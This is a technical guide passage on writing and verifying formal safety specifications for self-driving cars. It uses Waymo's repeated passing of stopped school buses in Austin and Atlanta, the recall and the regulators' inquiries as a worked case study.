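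### When a partial specification is worth proving

Every real specification is partial, so an objection to proving partial specifications would apply to all proof. If a proof shows that the car never hits the vehicle ahead under stated assumptions, that remains true however many other rules are missing. Adding a rule later doesn't invalidate the proof, as long as the policy stays the same. A failed proof is useful too, because a counterexample that violates a good rule is a fault even if other rules are missing.

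The crash data give a rough idea of how much one proof can cover. Front-to-rear crashes make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates, and some of those involve being hit from behind. A perfect proof about the vehicle ahead would therefore address at most about a sixth of the injury crashes, while crashes at intersections make up nearly 40%. A learned policy will have a different mix of crashes than human drivers do, but a team with time for only one proof could use figures like these to decide what to prove.

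A partial proof gives false assurance in several circumstances:

- **Somebody reports it without its scope.** "Formally verified" on a slide can easily become "safe" in the minds of those who approve the car. The list of known omissions should appear on the same page as the result.
- **The policy meets the proved rule by failing at something else.** A policy that brakes hard at every doubtful moment may never hit the car ahead, but the lorry behind may hit it.
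- **An assumption depends on an omitted requirement.** A proof about a planner that receives an object list, for example, needs a matching requirement for the perception system.
- **The proof replaces other evidence.** If a manager cuts the examiners' hours because the distance rule is proved, the car may reach the road less thoroughly checked than before.

To find out whether a proved rule can be satisfied by bad driving, the reviewer can ask a driving examiner to describe the easiest way a car could satisfy it. If that would be acceptable driving, the proof is worth reporting on its own. If it would mean stopping in the road, swerving or never setting off, the team should withhold the result until it has also checked the rule that forbids that behavior.

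## Revising the specification after failures on the road

Some faults in a specification, or in the car that must meet it, appear only once the car is in service. Waymo's trouble with school buses is a well-documented example. While children get on or off, an American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm (a small stop sign on the driver's side), and other traffic has to wait. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin, before and after the company changed its software to prevent this.

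### From the first reports to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children getting off and then the extended stop arm. The regulator, NHTSA, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

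Austin had a fuller record because all 519 of its school district's buses have cameras. The cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo's engineers identified a fault in October, and the company installed an update across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

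On 5 November Waymo wrote to reassure Austin ISD about the update. The school district's lawyers replied on 20 November in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They counted five more violations since Waymo's letter. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

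Those five violations don't prove that the update failed, because they all happened by 14 November and some cars may not have received it until the 17th. This delay is less likely to explain later violations. Austin's count reached 20 by 1 December. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall required no further work because every car already had the update.

In early December the district also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

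There were five violations in the two months after 14 November, or about 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. The later period includes the Christmas holidays, when few school buses run, so the true improvement was probably smaller.

### What the recall report gives as the cause

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) leaves the field for the cause blank, but it gives a more specific explanation of the case than the conflict between two rules that first seems responsible. One rule tells the car to stay stopped for a school bus, and the other tells it not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses.

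Waymo's software already had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles. According to the company, the problem began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes moved off because its software inferred that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.

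A car that waits while a school bus loads children doesn't delay the bus, because the bus isn't ready to leave. The two rules therefore don't conflict here, and the car moved because of a wrong prediction. They could conflict if, for example, a public bus were waiting behind the car. The experts would then have to rank the two rules, and staying stopped should surely come first.

Waymo's update gave priority to staying stopped. This is a sensible repair because it works even when the prediction is wrong. But the company doesn't say whether it also corrected the predictions, and if it didn't, they could cause different mistakes in other situations.

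The explanation also doesn't account for every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from the period between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven were not among the 12. Some may have happened before the August release reached the cars, and others may have had a different cause.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested a broader cause in The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026). She suspects Waymo has been moving from separate modules towards end-to-end learning, and thinks the incidents look like the result. Waymo says it uses a mixture of the two. In its recall report, the company blames a change to one part of the software but doesn't say whether that part was learned, so Cummings's explanation remains a guess.

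### A wrong answer from Michigan

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. It has described one incident in detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus facing it on the other side of an undivided road. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, who advises the company's cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

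School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings in its headline. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and as of September 2026 the board had not given a probable cause. It has not explained why the car needed to query the assistant or what the assistant could see. The question was also poor, because "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off.

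This drive could comply with a specification that covers only the driving software. If the software treats the remote assistant's answer as fact, it registers the signals as off, and the duty to wait ends. NHTSA avoided this problem in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) by defining the system to include everything on or off the vehicle that contributes to automated driving. It also asked Waymo for the criteria by which the software or a remote assistant decides that a car may proceed.

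A team could also write a rule for the remote assistant. For example, the assistant could keep the car waiting but could not release it while the car's cameras still detected a red light or a stop arm. If the assistant and the cameras disagreed, the car would stay stopped and a second person would check.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by people, so a policy that imitates local drivers could learn to pass illegally too.

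### Where the inquiries stand

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. It also reports six violations recorded by Atlanta's public schools.

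NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes. Without that total and the number of buses the cars met, outsiders can't calculate an incident rate. The period after the update is also much longer than the roughly two months in which the faulty release was in wide use. Most of the incidents came after the update, which shows that violations continued but not that the update had no effect.

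Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car that passes a bus may never receive a citation if the bus has no cameras.

### Writing the school bus rule

Texas law is fairly exact about when a driver has to wait. Under the text in Public.Law's *Passing a School Bus; Offense*, a driver approaching from either direction must stop before reaching a school bus that has stopped for students and is operating its signals. The driver may go on only when the bus moves again, the bus driver signals them to proceed, or the signals end. With the names shortened, a team could write:

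`G( must_stop → (short_of_bus U released) ∨ G short_of_bus )`

Whenever the car has to stop, it must stay short of the bus until something releases it. The last part covers recordings that end while the car is still waiting. Most of the difficulty is in the predicates.

Like the earlier rule about people on a crossing, this one can't require an instant stop. At 35 mph, the limit on the Austin street, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 38 m to stop. So `must_stop` should apply only when the car still has that much room. The experts should add a separate rule to slow down for a school bus that is pulling in. Otherwise, a car could avoid the duty to stop by arriving too fast. NHTSA's request covers this earlier moment because it includes any bus that shows signs of preparing to load or unload.

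`released` has three parts, and the first could be dangerous. If the bus rolls forward half a metre with its lights still flashing, the statute's wording appears to let traffic go, though a child may be in the road. NHTSA's request counts any pass while the stop arm is out. A cautious team would do the same and have a lawyer confirm that waiting longer is legal. If the car can't reliably recognise a wave from the bus driver, the team can leave the wave out of `released`, but then needs another way to release a car stuck behind a bus with faulty lights.

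Drivers don't have to stop for a bus on a separate roadway. FindLaw's *Passing a School Bus; Offense* defines separate roadways as those divided by a physical barrier, a space where vehicles may not drive, or a dividing section built to impede traffic. A left-turn lane alone doesn't count. The street in the January incident had a left-turn lane, so labelling the road "divided" on a map because of that lane would have wrongly exempted the car from stopping.

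The car may also be unable to see the stop arm, either because a lorry hides it or because the car is on the bus's right, as in Atlanta. The predicate should therefore describe the bus's actual signals, and a second rule should specify what the car assumes when it can't see them. The car could treat a stationary school bus as signalling until it has had a clear view of the lights and the arm. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so the software also shouldn't conclude from a few dark frames that the signals have ended.

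`short_of_bus` has to specify how far from the bus an oncoming car must stop. Children often cross in front of the bus, so a car that stops level with the front bumper may be standing in their path. A school bus driver could say how much room the children need. If the experts also want to keep the car from creeping forward while it waits, the team has to add a rule that its speed stays at zero.

Hafezizadeh said that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like a stop sign. An engineer could make the same mistake by adapting the earlier stop-sign formula:

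`G( passes_bus ∧ signals_on → O( bus_ahead ∧ standstill ) )`

This formula requires the car to have stopped at some point before it passes the bus. The table compares it with the longer formula, evaluated first on the software's estimate of the bus's signals and then on the real signals. The table assumes that the software accepts whatever the remote assistant reports.

| Drive | Stop-sign formula | Longer formula, software's beliefs | Longer formula, real signals |
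|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the signals but doesn't stop | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Stops, then moves off with the stop arm still out | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| Stops, then moves off after a remote assistant wrongly answers "No" | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
| Passes on the far side of a barrier without stopping | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Waits until the signals end | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

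A car that stops and then moves off satisfies the stop-sign formula, and this is the behaviour in Waymo's recall. A runtime monitor would miss the violation in the third drive, so finding it requires outside evidence, such as video from the bus.

### Finding out what failed

After an incident, the team should reconstruct what happened, calculate the specification's predicates from that reconstruction, and compare the results with the values the car used.

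| Fault | What the team finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The drive satisfies the formula, but the experts fail it | The rule requires the car to stop but not to wait |
| Perception | The car's value for a predicate differs from the video | The software misses a stop arm behind a lorry |
| Policy | The car had the facts it needed and still broke the rule | The car sees the signals but wrongly predicts that it is in the bus's way |
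| Human operation | Somebody gave the car a wrong answer or instruction | The remote assistant answers "No" |

An incident can have more than one fault. The one on 12 January involved a wrong human answer, perhaps a perception problem that made the car ask, and perhaps a missing rule about what such an answer may override. The autumn violations are harder to classify from outside because Waymo hasn't published its written priorities. If they put staying stopped first, the policy broke them, but if they put keeping out of the way first, the specification was wrong as well.

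Before settling on a cause, the team should check how many of the known incidents it explains. Seven unexplained violations in Austin were a good reason to keep looking.

The team also has to decide what the cars may do in the meantime, and one option is to narrow the ODD. Waymo has done this for other faults. NHTSA records that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a remedy for software that let cars drive into standing water, and that it restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones on freeways.

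Cummings thought a pause around Austin's school buses would have been easy because it would have lasted about an hour and a half a day. The district asked for just over eight hours, which would have removed much of the service. A compromise would have been to keep the cars off streets with active bus stops when buses use them.

### Amending, retesting and confirming

The team should change the part that failed and record why. If a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, the team may need to improve the question and the training, since changing only the formula or the policy would allow the same mistake to happen again.

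Waymo's August release broke the cars' behaviour around school buses by changing how they predict other road users. The team therefore has to rerun the scenes for every safety rule whenever any part of the system changes, even if nobody has changed the rule.

For the school bus rule, the scenes should include every known violation and variations on each:

- The car approaches from behind, from the front and from a side street.
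- The lights come on when the car is 60 m away, then 40 m, then 20 m.
- A lorry hides the stop arm.
- Other drivers pass the bus while the car waits.
- A public bus or an ambulance waits behind the car.
- The remote assistant gives a wrong answer, or none.
- The school bus is parked with its signals off, or is across a barrier, and the car should go on.

The four-hour session in Austin could show whether the cars recognised different buses and lights. Waymo's chief safety officer later told a Senate hearing that the company was working with the district to collect data on lighting patterns. The session, with two cars in a parking lot, was much less likely to reproduce a stream of drivers passing the bus.

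School bus drivers, a police officer and a traffic lawyer can then judge a sample of the new drives in the blind review described earlier. They should also see any drive that changed for the worse, such as one where the car now stays stopped when it should move out of an ambulance's way.

After the update goes out, the team has to wait long enough to tell whether it worked. If Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week had continued, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing none in two school weeks. At 0.6 violations a week, the team would need five school weeks without one to be equally confident.

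### What companies have to report

American crash-reporting rules were little help in finding these violations, which journalists and the district's cameras revealed. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the report required by Standing General Order 2021-01 five days later, according to NHTSA. That order covers crashes, so a company may not have to report under it when a car passes a school bus without touching anyone. NHTSA's request to Waymo has a separate category for such incidents.

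EU approval rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities, and UN Regulation No. 185 will do the same where it takes effect. A specification can make this monitoring more useful, because a violated formula identifies a reportable event even without a crash.

NHTSA's request to Waymo is a good guide to what a team should record for each event. The agency asked for the exact software version, the time at which the car requested remote help, and video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it. It also asked for the car's planned paths and its predictions of what other road users would do, which could show whether a car moved off because its software calculated that it was blocking a bus. NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and the team should log the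 uneventful encounters too.
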